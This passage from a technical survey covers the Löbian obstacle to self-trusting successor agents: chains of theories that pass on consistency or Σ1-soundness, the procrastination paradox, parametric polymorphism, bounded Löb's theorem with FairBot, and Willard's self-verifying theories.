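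F(n+1) is consistent, so the only axiom of F(n) that is not in PA is true, and F(n) is therefore sound. The derivation of "ZF is inconsistent" no longer works, because it needs reflection for a Σ1 sentence, and each F(n) has reflection only for Π1 sentences about F(n+1).

However, such a chain works only for goals where S(b) is a Π1 sentence, such as "the pressure never exceeds 80".

The theories also become slightly weaker along the chain. F(n) proves everything that F(n+1) does, since it proves the one Π1 axiom that F(n+1) adds to PA. It also proves Con(F(n+1)), which F(n+1) cannot prove. Logicians often measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which is roughly how far through the ordinals the theory can prove that every descending sequence stops. For PA this is ε0. These ordinals never increase along the chain and cannot decrease forever, so from some point on they are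 all equal, and the chain passes the test of indefinite succession. Fallenstein conjectured that they equal ε0 from the start.

Fallenstein notes that the condition ψ(n) can instead be "n does not code a contradiction in F(0)", which does not mention set theory. PA can then prove that if F(0) were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to one of the theories PA, PA + Con(PA), and so on, each of which adds the consistency of the one before. A designer who believes that all these theories are consistent can therefore conclude that the chain is consistent without assuming anything about ZFC.

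Haim Gaifman had already asked whether such a chain exists, and Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had each shown that it does. A program can list sound extensions of PA, each of which proves the next consistent. They also proved that, unless the theories are inconsistent, PA cannot prove the general statement that for every n, theory n proves theory n+1 consistent. The argument against the simple chain shows why, at least when PA can verify that every theory in the chain contains PA. If PA could prove the general statement, it could carry out step 3 and derive that every theory is inconsistent.

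An agent can approve its successor without the general statement. For a Π1 goal, agent 0 only has to prove that F(1) is consistent.

### Passing on Σ1-soundness

A parent with a goal such as "the pressure eventually returns to normal" needs to prove that its successor's theory is Σ1-sound. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) shows that there is also an infinite chain of theories in which each proves the next one Σ1-sound. The chain starts from elementary arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA. Theory number n adds an axiom stating that some number p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 sentence, and that adding statements of Σ1-soundness p − n times, starting from elementary arithmetic, yields a Σ1-sound theory.

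IΣ2 is sound, so no ordinary number p satisfies the axiom. This means p is nonstandard in any model of the theory, and subtracting 1 for each successor never brings the count to 0. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that the false axiom leads to no false Σ1 theorems. But an agent whose base theory extends PA cannot use this chain, because PA proves that IΣ2 is Σ1-sound, which contradicts the axiom.

A construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids this problem and gives a chain of sound theories. They state it for a range of base theories and levels of soundness. For PA and Σ1-soundness, it works as follows. Let W be IΣ1 together with the statement that PA remains Σ1-sound however many times one adds its Σ1-soundness as an axiom. Then L(n) is PA together with the axiom

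"L(n+1) is Σ1-sound",

but L(n) includes this axiom only if every Σ1 sentence with a proof in W coded by a number up to n is true. A program can still list the axioms of L(n). It finds the finitely many Σ1 sentences in question, searches for a number that confirms each one, and adds the axiom when all the searches have succeeded. Since W is sound, they always succeed, so every L(n) has the axiom.

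The proof that the chain works is Hilton's argument, with "contradiction" replaced by "false Σ1 sentence". We reason in W, assuming that W proves a false Σ1 sentence, and let n be the smallest code of such a proof. Then L(n) has no extra axiom, and L(0) is no stronger than the theory obtained by adding Σ1-soundness to PA n times, together with some true Π1 sentences. W proves that this theory is Σ1-sound. So W proves "if W is not Σ1-sound, then L(0) is".

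Suppose L(0) is not Σ1-sound. This would be a true Σ2 sentence, and adding it to W would let W prove its own Σ1-soundness. The version of Gödel's second theorem for 1-provability rules this out, so L(0) is Σ1-sound. L(0) proves the Π2 statement that L(1) is Σ1-sound, so that statement is true, and the same reasoning applies to each later theory. Therefore, every axiom the chain adds to PA is true.

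The valve machine can thus have an endless line of successors, all reasoning in sound theories, whether its goal is "the pressure eventually returns to normal" or the Π2 goal "every request gets an answer". The falsehood in Herreshoff's chain does not reappear, because the counterpart of I is now the Σ2 sentence "W proves a false Σ1 sentence", and L(n) does not have reflection for Σ2 sentences about L(n+1).

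### Why Σ2-soundness runs out

The same construction fails at the next level if a program has to list the axioms. L(n) would need to include its axiom only if certain Σ2 sentences were true, and no search is guaranteed to confirm a true Σ2 sentence. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list a sequence of Σ2-sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is Σ2-sound. They call Σ2-soundness 2-consistency, because a theory has it exactly when it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. Their result applies to theories that contain BΣ1, a weak fragment of PA, and have axioms that a program can list.

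The proof is short. Let DS be the sentence "some program lists a sequence of theories in which the first is Σ2-sound and each proves that the next is Σ2-sound". Reason in BΣ1 + DS:

1. Take such a sequence T(0), T(1), T(2), …, and remove T(0) from it.
2. In the shortened sequence, each theory still proves that the next is Σ2-sound. This is a true Π2 sentence, since it states that for every n there is a proof.
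3. T(0) is Σ2-sound, so it is consistent with that sentence.
4. T(0) also proves that T(1) is Σ2-sound. Together with the sentence from step 2, this implies DS for the shortened sequence.
5. So T(0) + DS is consistent, and therefore BΣ1 + DS is consistent.

BΣ1 + DS proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. BΣ1 therefore refutes DS, and since BΣ1 is sound, DS is false.

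Step 3 fails for a chain of Σ1-sound theories, because a Σ1-sound theory can be inconsistent with a true Π2 sentence. The theorem is therefore compatible with the chains of F(n) and L(n), whose theories are sound, and hence Σ2-sound, but do not all prove that the next is Σ2-sound. In Herreshoff's chain, each theory proves that the next is Σ2-sound, but H(0) is not even Σ1-sound.

| What each theory proves about the next | What the theories themselves satisfy | Can a program list an endless chain? |
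|---|---|---|
| All of uniform reflection | Consistent extensions of PA | Yes (Visser, Herreshoff), but Herreshoff's theories prove a false Σ1 sentence |
| Consistency | Sound extensions of PA | Yes (Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay; Fallenstein) |
| Σ1-soundness | Sound extensions of PA | Yes (Łełyk and Walsh) |
| Σ2-soundness | Σ2-sound extensions of BΣ1 | No (Pakhomov and Walsh) |

Among these levels, Σ1-soundness is therefore the highest that sound theories can pass on forever when a program lists the chain. If the first few successors need more than this, the designer can add finitely many stronger theories above the chain, the lowest being L(0) plus reflection for L(0). Later successors then continue along the endless chain. The theorem also does not settle whether a chain could serve one particular Σ2 goal, such as "from some point on the program makes no errors", because a parent with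 a fixed goal needs reflection only for the sentences S(b), whereas Σ2-soundness covers every Σ2 sentence.

### Chains that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether a more complex sequence could pass on Σ2-soundness. In 2021 Walsh listed one version as open, for sequences that a program can produce if it may revise each answer finitely many times. Łełyk and Walsh have since found that the answer depends on how an arithmetical formula describes the sequence.

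A Π1 formula can describe an endless chain of Σ2-sound theories, each of which proves that the next is Σ2-sound, if the formula directly specifies which sentences are axioms of theory n. The formula can instead assign to each n a program that lists the axioms. No Σ2 formula of this kind describes such a chain if each theory must also prove that the formula assigns some program to the next position. This result covers the sequences in Walsh's question. A Π2 formula of this kind can describe such a chain if each theory need only prove that any program the formula assigns to the next position lists a Σ2-sound theory.

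The positive result for direct descriptions is of limited use to an agent. In the simplest version, which uses a Σ2 formula, each theory is the base theory plus one sentence, and a program could write down that sentence for every n. Theory n proves that the next theory, as the formula describes it, is Σ2-sound. It cannot always prove this about the next theory as the program lists it, since that would contradict the theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh. A parent that reads its successor's code has the program, so it needs a soundness proof for the theory as the program lists it.

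If the agents and their environment are all computable, one program can simulate the whole history and list every agent's theory in order. The theorem about listed sequences then implies that in an endless line of such agents with Σ2-sound theories, at least one parent cannot prove that its successor's theory is Σ2-sound.

Trust in Π¹₁-soundness is stronger still, and it rules out even endless sequences that no program can list. A Π¹₁ sentence says that every set of natural numbers has some arithmetical property, as in "this ordering has no infinite descending sequence". The theory ACA0 can express such sentences, and it proves the same arithmetical theorems as PA. Pakhomov and Walsh showed that there is no endless sequence of any kind in which each theory is a Π¹₁-sound extension of ACA0, has axioms that a program can list, and proves that the next theory is Π¹₁-sound. Their proof resembles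 the one for Σ2-soundness, except that "such a sequence exists" is now a claim about sets, and a Π¹₁-sound theory is consistent with every true claim that some set has a given arithmetical property.

Walsh's *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) extends the result to theories whose axioms no program can list, provided that a formula of the form "there is a set X such that …" defines the axioms and the theories extend Σ¹₁-AC0, which is ACA0 with an additional axiom scheme for choosing sets. The proof uses proof-theoretic ordinals instead of Gödel's theorem. If one theory proves that another is Π¹₁-sound, it also proves that some ordering as long as the other theory's ordinal has no infinite descending sequence, so its own ordinal must be larger. Each handover lowers the ordinal, so the chain must end, as in the original result.

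## The procrastination paradox: each agent leaves the task to the next

An endless chain of trust is useful only if some agent in the chain eventually does the work. Yudkowsky's "The Procrastination Paradox", a report MIRI published after its December 2013 workshop, describes how this can fail to happen, and Fallenstein and Soares give a short version. An agent's only goal is for a certain button to be pressed, at any time. Each day the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice the next day.

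When the agent considers waiting, it reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have an argument that someone will press it even if it waits again. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait today. The same reasoning applies every day, so the agent never presses the button.

### The agent's proof

Agent n acts on day n, starting from day 0, and agent n+1 is its successor. Agent n reasons in a theory T(n) that extends PA. Let P(n) be "agent n presses the button" and let G(n) be "some agent presses the button on day n or later". Agent n waits only if it has a proof in T(n) of G(n+1). Otherwise it presses.

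| Line | What agent n proves in T(n) | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either P(n+1), or agent n+1 has a proof in T(n+1) of G(n+2) | The successor's code |
| 2 | If T(n+1) proves G(n+2), then G(n+2) | Trust in the successor's theory |
| 3 | P(n+1) or G(n+2) | Logic, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | G(n+1) | The definition of G, from 3 |

Line 4 lets the agent wait. If every agent finds this proof, every agent waits, and line 4 is false on every day. Line 1 is true, because the agents follow their code, and the last two lines follow by simple logic. The error is therefore in line 2. The successor's theory proves that some agent will press the button, but none does.

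Fallenstein and Soares formalize the argument with a single theory T that all the agents share and that has reflection for itself. Such a theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, and the button argument is one way to derive a contradiction. PA can verify that the agents accept the same proof every day, so T proves that no agent ever presses the button. T also proves, by line 4, that some agent does press it.

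Herreshoff's conditional chain avoids the contradiction, but its agents can still procrastinate. Let agent n reason in H(n). To get line 2, it has to check by a finite calculation that n does not code a contradiction in ZF. Suppose each agent does this calculation, completes the proof if it can, and looks for no other proof. Then agent n presses the button only if n codes a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, no agent ever presses it. *Vingean reflection* reaches the same conclusion about Herreshoff's chain and attributes the failure to the trust the chain was designed to provide.

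Every H(n) proves the false sentence "ZF is inconsistent". For these agents, PA proves that this sentence is equivalent to "some agent presses the button". Every H(n) therefore also proves the false prediction that some agent will press the button, and the agents act on it.

### Which assumption fails

Suppose a program can calculate what each agent does on each day. Then P(n) can be checked mechanically, and G(1), "some agent presses the button on day 1 or later", is a Σ1 sentence. If no agent ever presses the button, agent 0 has a proof of this false sentence, so T(0) is not Σ1-sound. Therefore, if T(0) is Σ1-sound, the button gets pressed, whatever theories the later agents use.

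T(0) is also ω-inconsistent in this case. It proves "some agent from day 1 on presses", but it also proves "agent 1 does not press", "agent 2 does not press" and so on, because each of these is true and can be checked by calculation.

If T(0) does not fully describe the agents, its prediction about the button can be wrong without making it ω-inconsistent. Suppose each agent's proposals come from a component whose code does not appear in the theory. The four-line proof still works, because line 1 requires only that an agent never waits without a proof, but T(0) can no longer calculate what agent 5 will do. Its false prediction that some agent presses the button is a mistake about the world, and does not imply that any of its arithmetical theorems is false. The theory does not become ω-inconsistent even if a designer adds a log entry for each day so far. That requires entries for all the days,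 because only then does the theory prove that some agent presses while also proving, for each day, that no agent presses on that day.

A consistency check would not detect the problem in Herreshoff's chain, because H(0) is consistent if ZF is. The daily log doesn't help either, since an entry such as "nobody pressed the button on day 400" is already a theorem of H(0). The true sentence "nobody ever presses the button" would contradict the theory, but it does not follow from any finite number of entries.

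An agent could derive that sentence if it had the ω-rule, which allows the inference from P(0), P(1), P(2), … to "every number has P". But the rule needs infinitely many premises, so no agent can apply it to a log. *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2017) describes an ω-inconsistent theory as one in which a single use of this rule leads to a contradiction. The note uses Löb's theorem to derive Vann McGee's 1985 result that a broad family of theories of truth is ω-inconsistent.

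### What produces the failure

The agents never press the button because the goal has no deadline, each agent trusts its successor's proof that the goal will be achieved, and the chain of trust has no end. Changing any one of these conditions leads an agent to press the button, provided the theories are consistent.

Limiting an agent's trust in its successor can block the paradox. In Fallenstein's chain of theories F(n), each agent trusts its successor's theory only for Π1 sentences. G(n+2) is Σ1, so line 2 is unavailable. Line 2 is also unavailable if all the agents use ZFC, and the first agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

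When agents reason in the theories T+1, T+2, T+3, …, each can leave the button to an agent at a lower level. After finitely many steps, the task reaches the agent that reasons in T. That agent cannot use the argument to justify waiting, so it presses the button.

Suppose some agent must press the button on day 0, 1 or 2, and each agent waits only if it has proved that a later agent will press it in time. This case is easiest to analyze backward from the last day.

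| Day | What the agent must prove before waiting | Can it prove this? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Some agent presses after day 2 and no later than day 2 | No, because its theory refutes this and is consistent | Presses |
| 1 | Agent 2 presses | Yes, because agent 2 could wait only if its theory were inconsistent | Waits |
| 0 | Agent 1 or agent 2 presses | Yes, because agent 1 either presses or has proved that agent 2 will | Waits |

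The first two agents still leave the task to somebody else, but now they are right to do so. They only need to know that the next agent's theory is consistent, since all the sentences in the table can be checked mechanically. Herreshoff's chain therefore works for this goal, and would also work with a deadline of a million days. A shared theory that trusts itself would still fail, because it is inconsistent and so proves even the impossible sentence that agent 2 needs.

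The argument applies even though every real chain of agents ends, because it needs only the agents' theories to describe an endless chain. If the factory containing the button closes after 40 years and the agents' theories leave this out, the agents will wait for 40 years and never press the button. A person would see at once that waiting every day can't achieve the goal, so a formal model that doesn't capture this leaves out something important about good reasoning.

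The three features do not quite guarantee the failure. Łełyk and Walsh's chain L(0), L(1), L(2), … has all of them, because each theory proves that the next is Σ1-sound. Yet these theories are sound, so the button must get pressed. This happens because the agents have limited time to find their proofs. Before using line 2, agent n must complete the searches that confirm L(n)'s trust axiom, which can take extremely long. Suppose agent n has 1,000·(n+1) steps and presses if it runs out. If every agent finished in time, all of them would wait, and L(0) would have proved a false Σ1 sentence. So at least one agent runs out of time and presses the button. In Herreshoff's chain, by contrast, the calculation for day n is short enough that a designer can allow time for it every day.

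A similar failure can occur with copies instead of successors. In an example from *Vingean reflection*, an agent facing a difficult decision sees a copy of itself act in the same situation. The agent can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, so it could apparently save time by copying its action. A commenter objected that a reliable predictor could then name any action and tell the agent it was about to take it, and the agent would conclude that the action was safe and take it. The post now requires that the copy made the decision on its own, or at least that the chain of copies has a starting point. The commenter's more general requirement was that, for every decision, some version of the agent must actually have done the verification.

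*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) rules out one form of endless deferral by assumption. It proves tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, but only in decision problems without infinite loops of self-modification that never settle on a policy.

### Probabilistic logic and reflective oracles

The informal argument about the button needs only an agent that trusts its successor's confidence that someone will press the button; it does not mention proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to get around the Löbian obstacle with a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that this logic fails the button test in almost the same way as proof-based systems, a result Fallenstein wrote up in 2014. A commenter on the post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability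 to its own coherence* suggested a weaker reflection principle while looking for a way to break the proof of this failure.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program outputs 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program consults the oracle itself. If the program's probability equals the given one, the oracle may answer at random. In the button problem, let K(n) be a program that outputs 1 if agent n presses the button or if K(n+1) outputs 1. K(n) consults the oracle about K(n+1) instead of running infinitely many later programs. Agent n also asks the oracle about K(n+1). If K(n+1) outputs 1 with probability below 1, the agent must press. If the probability is exactly 1, the oracle can answer either way, so the agent may press or wait.

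Every K(n) must then output 1 with probability 1:

1. Suppose K(n) outputs 1 with probability below 1.
2. K(n) outputs 1 whenever K(n+1) does, so K(n+1) also outputs 1 with probability below 1.
3. Agent n must therefore press.
4. But if agent n presses, K(n) outputs 1 with probability 1, which contradicts step 1.

This places no restriction on the agents. It is consistent for every agent to press, and also for no agent ever to press while the oracle continues to treat a later press as certain. Each K(n) is correct given K(n+1), but this doesn't require any agent to press. Reflective oracles allow the failure without forcing it, whereas the agents in Herreshoff's chain wait forever if ZF is consistent and they find the four-line proof every day.

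### Whether discounting removes the problem

Suppose pressing the button on day n is worth 0.9^n. Pressing it today, on day 0, is worth 1, and waiting is worth at most 0.9. If an agent waits only when it has proved that waiting is at least as good as pressing now, it will press immediately, as long as its theory is consistent. It can still prove that some later agent will press, but that is no longer enough to justify waiting.

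Discounting can also turn an open-ended goal into one with a deadline. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, "the outcome is worth at least 0.5" means that someone presses the button by day 6. A designer can therefore use the three-day argument with more days. One proposal for reflective oracles generalizes this by requiring utility to be a continuous function of the agents' actions, so that sufficiently late actions make very little difference. A proof that the agents act optimally should then be possible, but the proposal didn't include one.

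The discount helps only if it affects when an agent may wait. Suppose an agent may wait once it has proved that the outcome will be worth more than 0. Pressing the button on any day is worth more than 0, so the agent again only has to prove that some agent eventually presses it, and the agents in Herreshoff's chain can wait forever.

Discounting also changes the goal. The original agent's goal was for somebody to press the button, no matter when, and for some goals a designer may not want late events to count for almost nothing. If the goal is for a flourishing civilisation to survive, a continuous utility function implies that after some date the civilisation's end would make hardly any difference. A designer who rejects this needs another way to stop the agents from waiting forever.

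## Limiting trust to an unspecified or finite bound

In Herreshoff's chain and the sound chains that came after it, each agent reasons in its own theory. Fallenstein found a way for every agent in an endless chain to reason in the same theory. Each agent trusts its successor only up to some number that the theory never specifies. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft presents this method as "parametric polymorphism", a programming term for code that works the same way on any type of data. In this method, a proof has to work for any value of the number.

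### A theory with an unspecified number

Add a new constant κ to the language of PA, standing for some natural number. The theory Tκ consists of PA, with induction also for formulas that contain κ, together with the axioms

κ > 0 → ∀x (□κφ(ẋ, κ) → φ(x, κ − 1)),

one for each formula φ, where □κ stands for provability in Tκ itself. So if κ is above zero, whatever Tκ proves is true once κ − 1 replaces κ. Without the condition and the subtraction, these axioms would be uniform reflection for the theory itself, and Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent.

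Tκ is sound whatever natural number κ denotes. The proof is by induction on that number:

1. If κ denotes 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so every new axiom is true.
2. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ denotes n. Now let κ denote n + 1, and suppose Tκ proves φ(m, κ) for some number m.
3. Whatever follows from true axioms is true, so φ(m, κ) is true when κ denotes n. In other words, φ(m, n) is true.
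4. When κ denotes n + 1, φ(m, κ − 1) is the same claim as φ(m, n). The new axioms are therefore true for n + 1 as well.

It follows that every theorem of Tκ that doesn't mention κ is true. In fact, PA already proves all of these theorems. Any model of PA becomes a model of Tκ if κ denotes 0, so Tκ cannot prove an arithmetical sentence that fails in some model of PA.

Tκ gets stronger if we add a lower bound on κ. With the axiom κ ≥ 1, it proves uniform reflection for PA, and hence that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. In general, Tκ with the axiom κ ≥ n proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA+n, the theory n levels above PA in the hierarchy.

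### Approving a successor that uses the same theory

Suppose the valve machine must always keep the pressure at or below 80. Call an action "safe for t steps" if taking it keeps the pressure at or below 80 for the next t steps. The machine may take an action only after proving in Tκ that the action is safe for κ steps. Its proposed successor follows the same rule in the same theory and leaves the plant undisturbed if it finds no proof.

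| Line | What the parent proves in Tκ | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The successor takes an action b only if Tκ proves "b is safe for κ steps" | The successor's code |
| 2 | If κ > 0 and Tκ proves "b is safe for κ steps", then b is safe for κ − 1 steps | The new axiom |
| 3 | If κ > 0, whatever the successor does is safe for κ − 1 steps | Lines 1 and 2, and an undisturbed plant stays safe |
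| 4 | If κ > 0, installing the successor is safe for κ steps | Line 3, since the installation takes one safe step |
| 5 | If κ = 0, installing the successor is safe for κ steps | Zero steps leave no time for the pressure to rise |
| 6 | Installing the successor is safe for κ steps | Lines 4 and 5 |

Line 6 allows the parent to act. The parent loses one step of assurance about the successor's actions, but installing the successor takes one step, so the total is κ again. The successor can later use the same six lines to approve its own successor, and no agent has to move to a weaker theory.

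Someone outside the chain can conclude more than this. Line 6 is true when κ denotes 10, so installing the successor is safe for 10 steps. The same holds for every other number, so the pressure never exceeds 80. The agent cannot follow this reasoning. It can't even prove κ > 0, because Tκ allows κ to be 0, so as far as it can prove, the future it has to protect may already be over. It still acts well because Tκ sets no upper limit on κ, so a plan that works for only a million steps won't satisfy the rule.

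A designer might want to tell the agent that κ is at least 3, but then each successor must again be weaker than its parent. A parent with the axiom κ ≥ 3 can use the argument to approve a successor with the axiom κ ≥ 2, but not one with κ ≥ 3. If the agents need to know that Goodstein sequences reach 0, it is better to build Tκ from PA+1 instead of PA, so that every agent in the chain has the stronger arithmetic.

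The six lines also depend on the form of the goal. If the goal is for someone to press a button within κ steps, line 5 fails, because nobody can press it within zero steps. The agents therefore cannot use this argument to put off pressing the button. Nate Soares's "Fallenstein's Monster", a report on MIRI's list, contains an early version of a technique for more flexible goals, such as doing a task eventually and choosing the deadline later. Some open-ended goals remain difficult to express even with this technique.

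### An odd state of mind

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not offer Tκ as a model of what a real agent should believe. It is unclear what κ would represent to a rational agent, or what believing the axioms about κ would mean. An agent that took them literally would think that its responsibility ends after κ steps. It would also have no assurance that its successors' theory is consistent if κ is 0, and no reason to care. This objection is serious because the designer trusts the chain on the grounds that Tκ is true for every value of κ. An agent that also believed this could prove that Tκ is consistent, and so would reason in a stronger theory than Tκ.

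Tκ passes the test of indefinite succession but fails the others. If the agent finds a machine that has proved A in Tκ, where A doesn't mention κ, it can conclude only "if κ > 0, then A". The same happens when it reads its own code and considers what it will prove tomorrow. Tκ also proves that PA proves each case of Goodstein's theorem, but derives from this only "if κ > 0, every Goodstein sequence reaches 0". Weaver's result applies to Tκ and rules out a full repair. Tκ also fails the test with "A or A is provable", and the consistency of Tκ is an example.

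### An oracle and a transfinite bound

In a 2014 proposal, the agent can ask an oracle whether κ is greater than n, for any number n. The oracle always answers yes, and the agent can use that answer as an assumption. A parent can approve a successor that uses these answers because the parent knows that any n the successor's oracle confirms is within the limit. If κ were lowered by one, the successor would no longer match its parent, so the successor interprets each question as being about κ + 1. Since κ no longer measures time, the goal can be anything, such as "the output at each step m is m²".

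The agents still falsely expect the oracle to answer no eventually and the chain of equally capable successors to end, because they believe that κ is an ordinary number. As with an agent whose axioms rule out each particular number as the deadline, what they prove in pure arithmetic is true, but what they prove about their own future may be false, because their behaviour depends on the oracle and therefore on κ.

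In the button example, the agents can prove that someone will press the button and still wait forever. The proof works because, for any finite κ, the oracle would eventually answer no, and an agent that could no longer justify waiting would press the button. But the real oracle never answers no. When a MIRI researcher raised this problem, the proposal's author agreed and suggested allowing only goals whose failure would always show up after finitely many steps. This would allow "the pressure never exceeds 80" but exclude "someone presses the button." The MIRI researcher also pointed out that replacing the oracle's answers with a formula that the agent can prove for each n, but not for all n at once, would give Herreshoff's chain.

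The author then let κ stand for an ordinal, to correct the agents' expectation that the chain will end. An agent that knew that κ was at least ω would know that the chain is infinite, and one that knew that κ was at least ω·2 would also know that all its successors know this. The MIRI researcher objected that a decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends. The author replied that nothing decreases, because each agent's oracle shifts its answers to make up for the step.

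The author later found an error in the approval argument and withdrew the ordinal version. The argument has to lower κ by one, but an agent cannot take this step unless it knows that κ has an immediate predecessor, which ordinals such as ω lack. The error does not affect the version with natural numbers.

### Trusting proofs of limited length

A designer can also set a definite limit. Write □≤n A for "A has a proof in PA of at most n symbols". For each fixed n, PA proves

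□≤n A → A.

PA can justify trusting any particular proof by checking it. Only finitely many texts have at most n symbols, so PA can also justify trusting all proofs up to any fixed length n. Because every real agent has limited memory and time, this might seem to be all the trust it needs.

But checking every text takes exponentially long. A faster method relies on the fact that a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols, and PA can define truth for formulas of that size. PA can then prove that the axioms in such a proof are true and that the rules preserve truth, so the conclusion is true.

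Pavel Pudlák's work in the 1980s covers the case where A is a contradiction. The length of the shortest proof in PA that no contradiction has a PA proof of at most n symbols grows at most polynomially with n. It also grows at least as fast as some fixed positive power of n, so it cannot stay near the few symbols needed to write down n. This lower bound is a finite counterpart of Gödel's second theorem. PA can prove that it is consistent up to any given length, but the proofs must get longer as that length increases.

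Suppose, for illustration, that trusting proofs of n symbols takes a proof of n² symbols. A parent that can handle proofs of 10^12 symbols could then approve a successor limited to 10^6, which could approve one limited to 1,000, which could approve one limited to about 30. All of them would use PA, but the allowed proof length would eventually run out, just as the levels of the ladder do.

A length limit does not help Weaver's machine either. The machine has a brief argument that an astronomically long proof of A exists. Suppose the argument also gives a bound N on the proof's length. Then PA does prove □≤N A → A, which says that A holds if it has a proof of length at most N. But if PA's proof of this implication were short, the machine could combine it with its brief argument to get a short proof of A. So if A has no short proof, □≤N A → A has none either.

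### Löb's theorem for bounded proofs

A parent could avoid these costs if it had one short argument that covered every length limit at once. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that such an argument runs into the Löbian obstacle again. The theorem concerns a formula p(k), such as "valve setting k is safe", and a length limit f(k) that a program can calculate:

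**Parametric bounded Löb.** If T ⊢ ∀k (□≤f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then for some number K, T ⊢ ∀k > K, p(k).

Here □ stands for provability in T. Let E(m) be large enough that whenever a sentence has a proof of m symbols, T can prove in E(m) symbols that this proof exists. The limit f(k) must then grow faster than E(c·log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E to grow only linearly in proof systems designed for easy checking, in which case f(k) has to grow faster than log k, which is roughly the number of symbols needed to write k.

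Suppose the valve's controller can choose among infinitely many settings and may use up to k symbols to prove that setting k is safe. If the parent could prove that all such proofs are reliable, it could also prove that every setting after some point is safe. Apart from the finitely many earlier settings, this is the same unacceptable conclusion as in the original obstacle.

The proof follows Löb's, with a count of symbols at each step. It uses a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) is much smaller than f(k).

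1. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ(k) for which T proves, for every k, ψ(k) ↔ (□≤g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)). One fixed proof covers all k, so writing out the case for a particular k adds only about log k symbols.
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Combine this proof with a proof that it exists and with the equivalence from step 1. The result is a proof of p(k), and for large k it has fewer than f(k) symbols.
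3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true.
4. So for all large k, if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). By step 1, this is equivalent to ψ(k).
5. Steps 1 to 4 make up one fixed proof of ψ(k) for all large k. Applying it to a particular k takes about log k symbols, which is less than g(k) when k is large. T can verify this, so it proves □≤g(k) ψ(k).
6. By step 4, p(k) follows for all large k.

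This is compatible with PA's ability to prove □≤n A → A for each n separately, because those proofs get longer as n grows. The theorem applies when a single proof covers every k, so that each case has a proof of length about log k. With proofs that short, a parent can trust only conclusions that it could have proved without the successor, except perhaps for small k.

Critch mainly applies the theorem to a problem where its conclusion is desirable. Two programs play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. Whatever its opponent does, a program gains 1 point by defecting instead of cooperating, and the opponent loses 2. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, up to a length limit set by k. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

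When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each program seems to need the other to move first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". FairBot's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof within the limit, then p(k) is true. By the theorem, p(k) is provable for all large k, so both programs cooperate.

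Critch extends the result to any two programs, identical or not, that cooperate when they find such a proof, if they allow enough extra proof length for the size of the opponent's code and their parameters are large enough.

FairBot needs no assumption about soundness to prove "if p(k) is provable within the limit, then p(k)", because finding the proof causes it to cooperate. A proof that a valve setting is safe does not affect the pressure. In the button example the effect is reversed, since a proof that someone will press the button leads the agent not to press it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes Critch's approach as one that uses Löb's theorem, and presents its own logics as an alternative way to avoid the obstacle. It is an open question whether agents based on those logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

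### Willard's self-verifying theories

Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. An algorithm can recognise their axioms, but the theories are too weak for Gödel's second theorem to apply. They contain neither PA nor Robinson arithmetic, because they don't prove that multiplication is total (that every two numbers have a product).

The theories' language replaces addition and multiplication with functions such as subtraction and division, which never produce a result larger than the number they start from. The theories can still state facts about products. For example, "6 times 7 is 42" becomes a fact about dividing 42 by 6. But they can't prove that every two numbers have a product.

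Whether multiplication is total matters because repeated multiplication produces enormous numbers quickly. If we start with 2 and square it n times, the result has about 2^n binary digits, so a short proof can establish that a number exists even if it is too long to write out. Doubling n times gives only about n digits. Without total multiplication, a theory can still describe its own proofs, but it cannot carry out the diagonal construction that the usual proofs of Gödel's and Löb's theorems rely on.

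Willard can therefore add an axiom stating that the theory, including this axiom, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, but Willard's theories remain consistent as long as ordinary arithmetic is. A designer can also add true Π1 sentences in the theory's own language without losing this property. The theory could then contain much of what PA proves about programs that never issue a forbidden command.

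The consistency axiom covers a restricted kind of proof, the semantic tableau, which breaks a sentence into its parts and never proves a lemma for later use. For the theory to prove that its ordinary proofs, with lemmas, are consistent, Willard also has to give up the totality of addition. Even then, the theory does not prove □A → A for every A, only an approximation that limits the size of the numbers A is about.

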